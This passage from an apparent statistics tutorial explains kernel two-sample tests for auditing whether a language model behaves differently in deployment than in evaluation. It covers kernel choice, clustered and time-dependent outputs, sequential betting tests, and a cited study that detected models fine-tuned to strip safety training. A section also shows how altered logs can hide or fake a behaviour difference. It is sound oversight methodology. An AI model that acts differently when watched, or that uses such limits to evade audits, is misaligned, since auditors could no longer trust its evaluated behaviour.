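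The all-substrings kernel counts the runs of consecutive tokens that two texts share. It is characteristic, and it detects the change above because the two-word runs differ. But a reply of 250 tokens contains 31,375 runs, which makes the kernel slow to compute. Short, common runs also dominate the count, so a change in a rare long phrase can produce a small MMD.

Embedding-based kernels usually apply a Gaussian kernel to text embeddings. Unlike the two string kernels, they can count two differently worded refusals as similar. But the test can't detect a change that the embedding discards. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* that features learned for another task help only if they suit the difference between P and Q, which is hard to know in general. A later section compares text kernels on real language models.

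### How the kernel sets the number of outputs

An auditor can usefully compare kernels by the power of the resulting tests, but not by their MMD values. As *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out, multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies MMD² by the same constant, so a larger value may reflect only a change of units.

When P ≠ Q and n is large, T is approximately normal around MMD², as explained earlier. Write its standard deviation as σ/√n, where σ depends on P, Q and the kernel, and the threshold as r/n. The probability that T exceeds the threshold is then about

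power ≈ Φ(√n MMD²/σ − r/(√n σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. As n grows, the first term grows and the second shrinks, so the most powerful kernel is eventually the one with the largest signal-to-noise ratio:

J = MMD²/σ

Multiplying the kernel by ten multiplies both MMD² and σ by ten and leaves J unchanged.

For a yes/no behaviour whose rates differ by d, MMD² is 2d² and σ is 4d√V, so J = d/(2√V). At the 5% level with 80% power, the refusal formula then becomes n = 1.962/J². Doubling J cuts the number of outputs needed to a quarter.

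Suppose that in evaluation a model refuses 10% of requests, complies with a warning on 60% and complies without one on 30%, and that in deployment the shares are 15%, 40% and 45%. For this same P and Q, a kernel that compares replies only by whether they are refusals has J = 0.054 and needs 683 outputs per side, while one that compares them only by whether they contain a warning has J = 0.144 and needs 94.

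### Why the tested outputs can't simply pick the winner

The permutation test gives too many false alarms if you first try many kernels on the same samples and keep the one with the largest estimated J. When P = Q, this picks the kernel that best fits the chance differences between the two samples. With 20 kernels whose results are independent, the smallest of the 20 p-values is below 0.05 with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Related kernels raise the false-alarm rate less, while a neural network with enough parameters can raise it more.

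Shuffling the labels afterwards doesn't help, because the kernel was fitted to chance patterns in the real labelling, not to those in the shuffled ones. As Liu and colleagues note, the auditor would have to repeat the whole selection after every shuffle, so a test with 199 shuffles would require training a network 200 times.

An auditor can also keep the test's false positive rate at the chosen level with less computation. They can choose the kernel without using the labels that mark outputs as evaluation or deployment, raise the thresholds to account for the search over kernels, or choose the kernel on separate outputs.

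### The median-distance rule

The most common way to set a Gaussian kernel's bandwidth is to use the median distance between pairs of outputs in the pooled sample. Shuffling labels leaves the pool unchanged, so the bandwidth is the same for every shuffle and the permutation test keeps its exact level. The rule uses no extra outputs and requires no training.

*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) covers tests that compare responses while allowing for different inputs. Its experiments used five fixed kernel bandwidths, from 0.1 to 10, as well as the median rule.

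*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* found, over 500 repetitions of each scenario, that the median rule performed roughly as well as the best fixed bandwidth and sometimes slightly better. The two extreme bandwidths had noticeably lower power, but the false-alarm rate stayed near 5% for all six choices.

*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* reports that the rule fails when the distributions differ at a scale far from the median distance. The rule does badly on Blob, a standard benchmark in which both distributions consist of nine clusters of points with the same centres. The clusters are round in P but stretched in various directions in Q. Most pairs of points come from different clusters, so the median distance reflects the gaps between clusters, but P and Q differ only within clusters. Text embeddings could have the same structure if outputs cluster by topic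 and the model's behaviour changes within each topic.

English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, compared tests on Blob, with 1,000 repetitions at each sample size and a 5% level. Their power was:

| Test | 90 per side | 180 | 270 | 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median rule, Gaussian kernel | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Gaussian kernel chosen on half the data | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
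| Random-forest classifier | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| MMDAgg | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Their own test | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

With 360 points per side, the median rule was barely better than rejecting at random.

### Many kernels with corrected thresholds

MMDAgg, the method of Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, runs a test with each of several kernels and adjusts the thresholds jointly. With equal weights on c kernels, it works as follows:

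1. Choose the kernels without using the labels, for example ten bandwidths that cover the range of distances in the pooled sample.
2. Compute T for every kernel, with the real labels and with many shuffled ones.
3. For a trial level u, set each kernel's threshold so that a share u/c of its shuffled values exceeds it.
4. Use a second set of shuffles to estimate how often at least one kernel exceeds its threshold. Find the largest u that keeps this rate within α.
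5. Reject P = Q if any kernel's real value exceeds its threshold.

The test has level α at any sample size. The simpler Bonferroni correction would run each of ten tests at level 0.005, which by the refusal formula takes about 70% more outputs than using the best kernel alone. MMDAgg usually needs fewer outputs than that, because tests with similar kernels tend to raise false alarms on the same samples, which allows u to be larger than α. Searching over bandwidths adds only the log log factor described earlier to the minimax rate for smooth densities.

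MMD-FUSE, by Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), combines the normalised MMD values into one statistic, a soft maximum that gives most weight to the largest values. A single permutation test then sets the threshold. The auditor can choose the kernels from the data as long as the choice doesn't depend on the labels, so this method also tests on every output. On Blob the two methods had almost the same power.

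Adding more kernels doesn't always increase power. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *DUAL*, combined 20 kernels on Blob and found that some random subsets of five had higher power than the full set. In another experiment, they added a second kernel to a strong one. A slightly weaker kernel whose statistic was less correlated with the first kernel's was a better addition than one with higher power on its own. A kernel with very low power was a poor addition, even though its statistic was the least correlated.

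These tests merged the kernels' statistics into a single number, so a poor kernel could add noise to a good one. MMDAgg runs a separate test for each kernel, and Zhou and colleagues cite its developers' finding that using 100 or 1,000 kernels instead of 10 brought no gain in power. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* weights the vector of MMD estimates by the inverse of its covariance matrix, so that two nearly identical kernels don't count as independent evidence. Its threshold is valid only for large samples. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* also reports significant gains from combining kernels, using its permutation-free statistic.

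For text, an auditor could put Hamming, all-substrings and embedding kernels in the same collection. The permutation argument holds for any kernels, and the all-substrings and embedding kernels can detect changes that the Hamming kernel can't.

### Learned kernels and data splitting

All the kernels so far have a form that somebody chose in advance. A Gaussian kernel, for example, treats every region and direction alike, whereas the clusters in Blob stretch in different directions. Liu and colleagues instead train a neural network φ and use the kernel

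k(x, y) = [(1 − c) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + c] q(x, y)

where κ and q are Gaussian kernels and c is a small positive number. The network learns which features matter. The factor q compares the original outputs and, together with c, keeps the kernel characteristic even if training goes badly.

The auditor splits each side's outputs into a training set and a test set. They adjust the network to maximise the estimated J on the training set, then freeze the kernel and run an ordinary permutation test on the test set. If the outputs are independent, the kernel doesn't depend on the test outputs, so the test has level α.

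The guarantee for power is weaker. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimated J approaches the true J for all kernels in the class at once, so training finds the best kernel in the limit if there is a unique best one and the optimiser succeeds. But the error bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters and shrinks only like n^(−1/3), where n is the number of training outputs. With 100,000 parameters and 1,000 training outputs, the bound is around 80 before constants, far above the values of J in the refusal example. At realistic sample sizes, the evidence for learned kernels therefore comes from experiments.

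On images of handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues compared real images with ones from a generative model. Both kernels in this table went through training and testing on separate images:

| Images N | Gaussian kernel, trained bandwidth | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 400 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 600 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 800 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The Gaussian kernel needed about 800 images to reach 80% power, while the deep kernel needed about 310, estimated by interpolation. The gain was much smaller on four-dimensional particle-physics data, where power with 8,000 samples was 0.95 for the deep kernel and 0.92 for the Gaussian. A deep kernel helps most when a simple kernel suits the data poorly.

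Training on half the outputs leaves only half for the test. Since n is proportional to 1/J² in the refusal formula, the learned kernel must raise J by a factor of at least √2 to make up for this. In the Blob results, a Gaussian kernel chosen on half the data had a power of 0.56 at 360 points per side, while MMDAgg, which used all the points for its test, had 0.94. English and colleagues also gave the selection step extra points, so that 180 per side remained for the test. Power was then 0.51, close to the 0.56 from splitting 360, as expected, because both tests used 180 points per side for selection and 180 for testing.

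The best split between training and testing depends on the total number of outputs, N. Liu and colleagues derive a bound on power that is highest when the training set grows like (N√log N)^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is about 23% of 10,000 outputs but only 8% of a million. In practice the training share can be much larger. In Gerber and colleagues' neural-network tests, where the reported totals include training samples, most of the simulated samples went into choosing the kernel.

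Zhou and colleagues combine learning with aggregation by training several kernels together, using a criterion that favors high signal and low overlap. Their method then uses the training set to predict the sign of each component of the combined statistic, and keeps only the components whose sign in the test set matches the prediction. They set the threshold by resampling, repeating this selection each time, and prove that the false-alarm rate is at most α at any sample size. Over 1,000 repetitions on Blob, digit images and photographs, their method had higher power than MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and the deep kernel of Liu and colleagues.

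English and colleagues take the opposite approach, with a test that involves no training. It mixes every evaluation output with every deployment output, once with more weight on the first and once with more weight on the second, and adds noise at several scales. If P = Q, the two sets of mixtures have the same distribution, and a permutation test with exact level checks whether they do. On Blob, the test reached 80% power with about 240 points per side, compared with about 290 for MMDAgg, based on interpolation between the sample sizes in the table. With 200 digit images per side and a moderately hard difference to detect, its power was 0.77, compared with 0.62 for MMD-FUSE, 0.59 for MMDAgg and 0.08 for the median rule.

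These comparisons don't settle whether learning a kernel is worth the samples used to train it. Schrab and colleagues report that MMDAgg closely matches neural-network tests on real images, while Zhou and colleagues find a clear advantage for learned kernels. None of these experiments used text, so the ranking may be different for language-model outputs. An auditor who regularly compares evaluation and deployment can train the kernel on outputs from earlier audits and keep all the new outputs for the test. The test's level still holds if the earlier outputs are independent of the new ones, but the kernel will help only if the new difference resembles the earlier ones.

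### Classifier two-sample tests

A classifier test trains a model to tell evaluation outputs from deployment outputs, then measures its accuracy on held-out outputs. If P = Q, no classifier can beat 50% on average, so accuracy significantly above 50% is evidence of a difference. The method is easy to apply because the classifier can be any model that accepts text.

Liu and colleagues show that a classifier test is also an MMD test. Its kernel returns ¼ if the classifier labels both outputs as evaluation and 0 otherwise, and its MMD equals the gap between the classifier's accuracy and 50%. The classifier test is therefore a learned-kernel test with a very coarse kernel. It has the same guarantee on false alarms if the threshold comes from shuffling the held-out labels.

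In the running example, the best rule assigns refusals to deployment and everything else to evaluation, and its accuracy is only 52.5%. Detecting this with a permutation threshold takes about 540 held-out outputs per side. That is fewer than 683 because we know from training which side refuses more, so the test checks only one direction. With an equal amount of training data, the total is about 1,080 per side, assuming the classifier finds the right rule.

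Accuracy also treats a confident prediction and a near guess alike, which adds noise. Comparing the classifier's average scores on the two samples takes confidence into account. Across four benchmarks, Liu and colleagues found an average power of 0.55 for accuracy, 0.66 for average scores and 0.76 for deep kernels trained to maximise J. The same deep kernel averaged 0.60 when trained as a classifier and 0.65 when trained to maximise MMD alone, so the training criterion mattered as well as the form of the kernel.

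### Power in high dimension

Ramdas and co-authors found in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that kernel tests that set the bandwidth by a fixed rule, such as the median distance, lose power as dimensions are added if the KL divergence between the two distributions stays constant. They call alternatives that hold the divergence constant "fair".

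The earlier example of d normal coordinates, with a mean shift of 1 in the first, shows the mechanism. The typical distance between outputs grows like √d, and so does the bandwidth. With such a wide Gaussian kernel, T behaves like the squared distance between the two average vectors, apart from a scale factor. The shift adds 1 to this squared distance in every dimension. But each coordinate also adds chance variation, and together they give it a standard deviation of about 2√(2d)/n when P = Q. For 80% power the shift must be about 2.5 times as large, so

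n ≈ 7√d

This gives 70 outputs per side for 100 dimensions and 700 for 10,000, close to the earlier figures.

J is about 0.35 in this example whatever the dimension. The increase comes entirely from the threshold term r, which J omits because it vanishes for large n. Maximising J can therefore favour a kernel with many irrelevant features when the sample is small. Zhou and colleagues instead divide by the statistic's spread under the null hypothesis, which penalises irrelevant features.

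A learned kernel can reduce the loss of power by ignoring coordinates that don't matter, but it needs enough training outputs to find the ones that do. Liu and colleagues tested this with mixtures of two Gaussian clusters that differed only in how one pair of coordinates varied together. Deep kernels generally had the highest power as the dimension increased, but even in ten dimensions, with 4,000 samples, their power was only 0.66. English and colleagues acknowledge that their own test can also lose power against fair alternatives in high dimension.

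Permutation thresholds remain valid in high dimensions. Shekhar and colleagues prove that the normal threshold of their cross-MMD test is also valid for large samples, even when the dimension grows and the bandwidth is chosen from the data.

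## What if the outputs are not independent, or are checked repeatedly?

The thresholds in the earlier sections assume i.i.d. outputs, but samples of language-model outputs rarely meet this assumption. Auditors collect several replies to each prompt, some users send hundreds of requests, traffic changes from week to week, and logs have gaps. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) points out that, for i.i.d. samples, testing P = Q is equivalent to testing whether the pooled outputs are exchangeable. Without independence, this equivalence fails, and a permutation test can reject P = Q because related outputs resemble each other, even when evaluation and deployment outputs have the same distribution.

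### Several outputs from one prompt or user

Suppose an auditor writes 30 questions, paraphrases each in six ways and collects 180 replies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses question sets of this size and treats each question, rather than each reply, as the independent unit. Replies to paraphrases of the same question form a cluster, as do turns in the same conversation or requests from the same user.

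Let v be the variance of one reply's score, and r the correlation between two replies from the same cluster. The total score of a cluster with m replies has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so its variance is

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv × (1 + (m − 1)r)

If a cluster has m replies, each with variance v, and any two have correlation r, the variance of their sum is mv(1 + (m − 1)r). It would be mv if the replies were independent. The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is called the design effect. Different clusters are independent, so their variances add, and the same factor applies to the whole sample. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With six paraphrases per prompt and r = 0.3, the design effect is 2.5, so 180 replies count as 72 independent ones.

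Say the correlation between refusals in the same cluster is 0.3 and the overall refusal rate is 10%. If the model has refused one paraphrase, it refuses another in that cluster with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 37%.

More replies per question add less and less. However many the auditor collects, the effective sample size stays below the number of questions divided by r, which is 100 here:

| Replies per question | Design effect | Effective outputs from 30 questions | False alarms when shuffling single replies |
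|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 30 | 5% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 72 | 22% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 90 | 45% |
| 100 | 30.7 | 98 | 72% |

The last column uses a normal approximation for a refusal count tested at a nominal 5% level. Shuffling single replies breaks up the clusters, so the shuffled differences vary about as much as they would if the replies were independent. The standard error of the real difference is larger by a factor of the square root of the design effect. With a design effect of 2.5, a threshold set at 1.96 standard errors from the shuffled differences is only 1.24 true standard errors, and the real difference exceeds it by chance 22% of the time. Adding questions doesn't lower this rate, because the design effect depends only on m and r.

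Kaplan cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines for language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. With errors that small, a test at a nominal 5% level would have a false-alarm rate of 24% to 43%.

Kernel tests can do much worse. If every output has similarity 1 to itself, the correlation for a kernel is

r = (same-prompt similarity − different-prompt similarity) / (1 − different-prompt similarity)

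where both similarities are averages. Replies to one prompt share a topic, so an embedding kernel might give them an average similarity of 0.8, against 0.2 for replies to different prompts. That makes r = 0.75. The statistic T still compares different replies to the same prompt, so with 180 replies per side, six to a prompt, it averages about 0.034 even when P = Q. If the kernel's weights are spread evenly over 100 directions, shuffling single replies gives values that rarely exceed 0.005, so the test rejects almost every time.

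### Shuffling whole clusters

Auditors can restore the test's significance level by shuffling the "evaluation" and "deployment" labels across whole questions, so that all replies to a question keep the same label. If the questions are drawn independently and the clusters of replies have the same distribution in evaluation and deployment, the clusters are exchangeable and the earlier proof applies unchanged.

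This condition is slightly stronger than P = Q. If the evaluation sample has six replies per prompt and the deployment sample has one, the clusters differ in size, so they aren't exchangeable even when P = Q. The simplest solution is to keep one randomly chosen reply per prompt in each sample. When clusters are nested, the auditor should shuffle the largest ones. For example, requests from one user are related even if they come from separate conversations, so the auditor should shuffle users rather than conversations.

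If the evaluation and deployment outputs come from the same prompts, an auditor can compare them prompt by prompt. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) compares how accurately two models continue 37 well-known texts from fragments of six lengths, which gives 222 differences. A model that happens to have memorized one text well has an advantage at all six lengths, so the test averages each text's six differences into one score. It then flips the signs of the 37 scores at random to estimate how large their sum could be by chance.

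Shuffling clusters removes the extra false alarms, but the auditor has fewer effective outputs and so misses more differences. With 180 independent replies per side, an auditor can detect a rise in refusals from 10% to about 20.5% with 80% power. If those 180 replies are worth only 72 independent ones, the rate has to reach about 28%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% requires the equivalent of 683 independent replies per side, or about 1,710 actual replies to 285 questions.

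Repeated replies may still be worthwhile when questions are expensive. For a fixed budget, the best number of replies per question is

m = √((cost of a question / cost of a reply) × (1 − r)/r)

If writing a question takes as many resources as generating ten replies and r = 0.3, the best number of replies per question, m, is about five. When replies take almost no resources compared with questions, m can be larger, but the limit on the effective sample size still applies.

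Deployment clusters usually have unequal sizes. The m in the design effect is then the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of outputs, so a few large clusters can push it far above the average size. Suppose a sample of 1,000 requests contains 500 from one user and one each from 500 others. The average is about two requests per user, but m is 250.5. With r = 0.3, the sample counts as only about 13 independent requests. Keeping only one of the heavy user's requests would raise that to 501, but the sample would then represent users rather than requests.

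### Dependence over time

An AI agent that works through a long task produces a sequence in which each output depends on earlier ones. There are no separate clusters, but the dependence often fades. If outputs k steps apart have correlation a to the power k, the design effect for a long sequence is

1 + 2(a + a² + a³ + …) = (1 + a)/(1 − a)

This is 9 for a = 0.8, so detecting the change in refusals takes about 6,150 consecutive outputs per side instead of 683.

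A sequence is mixing if its distant parts are nearly independent. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton, 2014) uses a version called τ-mixing, which measures how much later outputs would have to change, on average, to become independent of all earlier ones. Its two-sample result requires this amount to shrink faster than one over the sixth power of the time gap between the earlier and later outputs. It also assumes that each sequence is stationary, meaning that its distribution doesn't change over time.

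Shuffling single outputs would destroy the dependence that the threshold has to account for. The wild bootstrap leaves the outputs in order and multiplies their similarities by random numbers instead. With n outputs per side it works as follows:

1. Pair the i-th evaluation output with the i-th deployment output. For each two pairs i and j, compute hᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ). The average of all hᵢⱼ is the square of the estimated MMD.
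2. Generate a sequence of random multipliers by Wₜ = exp(−1/ℓ) Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − exp(−2/ℓ)) Zₜ, where the Zₜ are independent standard normal variables.
3. Compute the average of WᵢWⱼhᵢⱼ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Reject if the real statistic exceeds the 1 − α quantile of the results.

The product WᵢWⱼ averages exp(−|i − j|/ℓ). For ℓ = 20, that is 0.95 for neighbours and 0.007 for outputs 100 steps apart. The bootstrap therefore preserves the dependence between nearby outputs, and its values vary as much as the real statistic does when P = Q. If P and Q differ, hᵢⱼ averages MMD² for distant pairs, but the multipliers' random signs cancel this out in the bootstrap. The threshold falls towards zero while the real statistic stays near MMD². The length ℓ has to grow with n, but more slowly.

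Chwialkowski and colleagues tested this on draws from a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm whose successive draws are correlated, and on synthetic sounds. P and Q were equal in all four comparisons below, and the nominal level was 5%:

| Samples | False alarms, shuffling | False alarms, wild bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws on both sides, 500 each | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Independent draws against Gibbs draws | 52.8% | 5.2% |
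| Gibbs draws on both sides | 68.0% | 6.0% |
| Sounds, 900 and 600 observations | 99.5% | 11.4% |

The sound samples were unequal in size, so they needed a version of the method that subtracts the average multiplier and tends to give too many false alarms. Its false alarm rate was 14.5% with 300 and 200 observations and fell only slowly as the samples grew. Unlike a permutation test, the wild bootstrap reaches the intended false alarm rate only in the limit of large samples. Its power to detect a real change in the sounds rose from 60% to 99.5% over the same range of sample sizes.

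Mixing is a strong assumption for a single trajectory. Suppose an agent settles on a strategy in its first few steps and keeps to it, which gives any two outputs of the trajectory a correlation of at least 0.3. By the limit from the previous table, with one cluster in place of 30, the whole trajectory counts for at most about three independent outputs. From a million steps, the auditor would learn precisely how the agent behaves under that strategy, but almost nothing about how often it chooses others. The auditor can't detect this problem from the trajectory alone, which may look stationary.

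One trajectory per side is therefore enough only if the agent would eventually show all its usual behaviour in a single run. Otherwise, each trajectory is a cluster, and the auditor needs many trajectories. With only one per side, shuffling whole trajectories can only swap the two labels. This leaves T unchanged, so the p-value is always 1.

### Changing traffic

A deployment sample collected over several weeks comes from several distributions. If Qₜ is the distribution in week t and wₜ the share of the sample from that week, the pooled sample represents the average

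Q̄ = Σ wₜ Qₜ

and the test compares P with Q̄. Suppose the refusal rate is 5% in the first half of the period and 15% in the second. Q̄ then has the same refusal rate of 10% as evaluation, and no number of outputs will reveal a difference in refusals. If the rate instead moves from 10% to 15% halfway through, the pooled rate is 12.5%. Detecting that takes about 2,500 outputs per side, whereas 683 from the second half alone would be enough.

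Changing traffic mostly causes missed differences. As long as the outputs are independent, predictable changes between weeks don't raise the false-alarm rate for the hypothesis P = Q̄. But a rejection may reflect a difference that has since disappeared. Also, an auditor who takes 1,000 outputs every week while traffic doubles gives the early weeks too much weight, so Q̄ isn't the distribution that users experience.

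Unpredictable changes do cause false alarms. A news story can fill one day's traffic with questions about a single topic, which makes the day a cluster. Even a tiny correlation matters when clusters are this large. With 10,000 outputs a day and r = 0.01, the design effect is 101, so each day counts as about 99 independent outputs. A sample of 140,000 outputs over two weeks counts as about 1,390. Spreading a smaller sample over more days would be better than collecting more from each day.

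The model can change over time, as can its users. Kaplan describes a study by Kirgis and co-authors, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in OpenAI's API. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Evaluation outputs collected before such a change no longer represent the deployed model, so the auditor should record when each output was collected and compare periods separately.

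### Altered or missing records

Logs can contain wrong entries, and someone with an interest in the result may have edited them. Either problem can make a test report a difference that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Schrab and Kim (2024), in *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, assume that up to c records have arbitrary wrong values. The auditor chooses c in advance but doesn't know which records are wrong.

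Their test uses the estimated MMD and the ordinary permutation threshold, but adds a safety margin. By the earlier bound of √2/n per record for non-negative kernels, where n is now the smaller sample size, altering c records can raise the real value by c√2/n and lower the shuffled threshold by the same amount. The test therefore rejects only if

estimated MMD > permutation threshold + 2√2 c/n

Its false-alarm rate is then at most α at any sample size, whatever the altered records contain.

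The margin is expensive. In the refusal example with 683 outputs per side, allowing for just five altered records raises the threshold from 0.050 to the true MMD of 0.071, which cuts the power from 80% to about 50%. The number of outputs needed for 80% power depends on the share of records that the auditor allows for. By a normal approximation, if the records turn out to be intact, it is:

| Share possibly altered | Outputs per side for 10% against 15% |
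|---|---|
| 0 | 686 |
| 0.5% | 1,070 |
| 1% | 1,910 |
| 2% | 17,200 |
| 2.5% | no number is enough |

No other test can avoid the limit in the last row. Suppose someone can alter 2.5% of the records in the deployment sample. If the true refusal rate in deployment is 10%, they can turn other replies into refusals until the log shows 12.5%. If the true rate is 15%, they can remove refusals until it also shows 12.5%. The auditor sees the same log either way, so more data can't help. If the gap between evaluation and deployment is smaller than the altered share, an editor could have created or erased all of it.

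Schrab and Kim prove that the smallest MMD their test can detect is of order 1/√n or c/n, whichever is larger, where n is the sample size and c is the number of altered records the test is designed to withstand. No test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Protecting against up to about √n altered records therefore raises the smallest detectable MMD by at most a constant factor. That is 100 records out of 10,000 (1%), or 1,000 out of a million (0.1%). The proof of power assumes that the two samples are similar in size and that the test uses many shuffles, about 4,500 for α = 0.05 and 80% power. In experiments, the test had much higher power than differentially private tests.

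The margin doesn't suit small changes to every record. If a new logging system trims a space from each output, all the records have changed, so c equals n and the test never rejects. Liu and Briol (2024) show that existing kernel tests for a related problem, comparing one sample with a known model, aren't robust to mild perturbations.

Missing records are harmless if they are a random subset. If they aren't, an auditor who knows how many are missing can replace them with placeholders and count those as altered. For example, if 5% of conversations are missing and the model refuses in 10% of the rest, the true rate could be anywhere from 9.5% to 14.5%. The auditor couldn't rule out a rise from 10% to 14%, even with a million conversations.

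### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Auditors who monitor a deployed model usually collect outputs over time. They may test every week on all the outputs so far, and report a difference as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. Even with i.i.d. outputs, each additional check raises the probability of a false alarm. If P = Q and the checks are equally spaced, a normal approximation puts the probability of at least one false alarm at about 8% with two checks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. This probability approaches 100% as the checks continue, because the standardised difference between two growing samples eventually exceeds any fixed threshold.

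An auditor who plans exactly ten checks can use the Bonferroni correction. It requires about 70% more outputs, as it does with ten kernels, and doesn't cover an eleventh check. A sequential test remains valid however many times the auditor checks.

Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, build such tests from a game. A fictitious bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis P = Q. In each round the bettor chooses a scoring function g, with values between −½ and ½, and a stake λ between −1 and 1. One new output then arrives from each side, and the wealth changes to

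new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(g(x) − g(y)))

If P = Q, the scores g(x) and g(y) have the same average, so the multiplier averages 1 and the bet is fair. The bettor must choose g and λ before seeing x and y, but can use all earlier outputs to do so. The test rejects P = Q when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

By Ville's inequality, when P = Q, a bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 has a probability of at most α of reaching 1/α, no matter how long the game lasts. For example, suppose α is 0.05 and the bettor stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Because every bet is fair and the wealth is never negative, the average final wealth can't exceed 1. If the bettor reached 20 in more than 5% of games, those games alone would raise the average above 1.

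### How long a sequential test takes

If P ≠ Q, a good bettor's wealth grows exponentially, and the growth rate determines the number of outputs needed. In the refusal example, the bettor should bet that deployment refuses more often. In 13.5% of rounds only the deployment output is a refusal and the bettor wins, in 8.5% only the evaluation output is and the bettor loses, and otherwise nothing changes. The best stake is (0.135 − 0.085)/(0.135 + 0.085) = 0.227. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by an average of

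0.135 log(1.227) + 0.085 log(0.773) = 0.0057

per round. Reaching 20 requires a total of log 20 = 3.0, so the test stops after a little over 520 pairs on average.

For small gaps d, the growth rate is about d²/2 divided by the share of rounds in which exactly one output is a refusal. The expected stopping time therefore follows the inverse-square law:

| Deployment refusal rate, against 10% in evaluation | Average pairs until rejection, with the best stake |
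|---|---|
| 20% | about 150 |
| 15% | about 520 |
| 12.5% | about 1,920 |

With a fixed sample size, the auditor has to guess the gap in advance. A sequential test stops early when the gap is large and continues when it is small. By a rough calculation for the 15% case, half of all audits stop within about 400 pairs, while a fifth are still running at 750. A fixed-size test needs about 540 pairs for 80% power if the direction of the change is also known. An auditor who wants to check at any time and still have 80% power by a deadline must therefore allow for about 40% more outputs, though the average audit is slightly shorter than the fixed-size test.

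These figures assume the best bet, which depends on the unknown P and Q. In their kernel version, Shekhar and Ramdas estimate the witness function from earlier outputs and use it as g. The first bets are poor, so the test takes longer than it would with the true witness function. The test needs no permutations, and on average it stops sooner when the difference is easier to detect. It stops only when it rejects, so if P = Q it usually runs forever. An auditor who gives up after 10,000 outputs without a rejection therefore can't conclude that P = Q.

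Betting handles repeated checks but not clustering. The bet must be fair given everything the bettor has already seen. If the next evaluation output answers the same prompt as the last ten, the bettor can predict it and gain wealth even when P = Q. An auditor can fix this by betting once per prompt or user and averaging g over all the outputs in that cluster. Betting handles changing traffic more easily than a permutation test does. Each round compares two outputs from the same time, so the bet stays fair if both distributions change together. Shekhar and Ramdas extend their test to distributions that change over time, where the outputs aren't exchangeable.

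### A sequential audit of language models

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply the idea to a model that may have changed since its evaluation. For each prompt, the test does the following:

1. Send the prompt to the original model and to the current one.
2. Score both replies for a chosen behaviour, such as toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Call the scores b and b′.
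3. Multiply the wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/exp(ε), where φ is a small neural network trained on earlier scores.
4. Report a change if the wealth has reached 1/α. Otherwise retrain φ on all the scores so far and continue with the next prompt.

The tolerance ε is the largest change the auditor will accept. Richter and colleagues measure the change as the largest gap between average scores that any network φ in their class can produce. They limit φ to values strictly between −½ and ½, so this gap is always smaller than the total variation distance between the two score distributions. If the gap is at most ε, the numerator in step 3 averages at most 1 + ε, which is no more than exp(ε), so the bet isn't favourable and Ville's inequality still applies.

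The tolerance can greatly reduce the test's power. Suppose the score is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, with independent replies and refusal rates of 10% and 15%. The distance can be almost 0.05, but even the best bet raises the logarithm of the wealth by an average of only 0.0057 per prompt. With ε = 0.01, the division in step 3 lowers that logarithm by 0.01 per prompt, so the wealth shrinks over time even though the distance is nearly five times the tolerance. Richter and colleagues' proof of eventual detection excludes such cases because it assumes that the expected logarithm of the multiplier is sufficiently positive.

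Richter and colleagues used no tolerance in their first experiments. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each. They tested every version 48 times by comparing toxicity scores, with up to 2,000 prompts per test and α = 0.05. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts to detect more distant versions.

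The false alarm rate, measured by comparing each original model with itself under different random seeds, stayed below 5% with up to 4,000 prompts. There were only 24 repetitions per model, so a rate below 5% means at most one false alarm for each model. Ville's inequality is therefore better evidence for the 5% level than this experiment.

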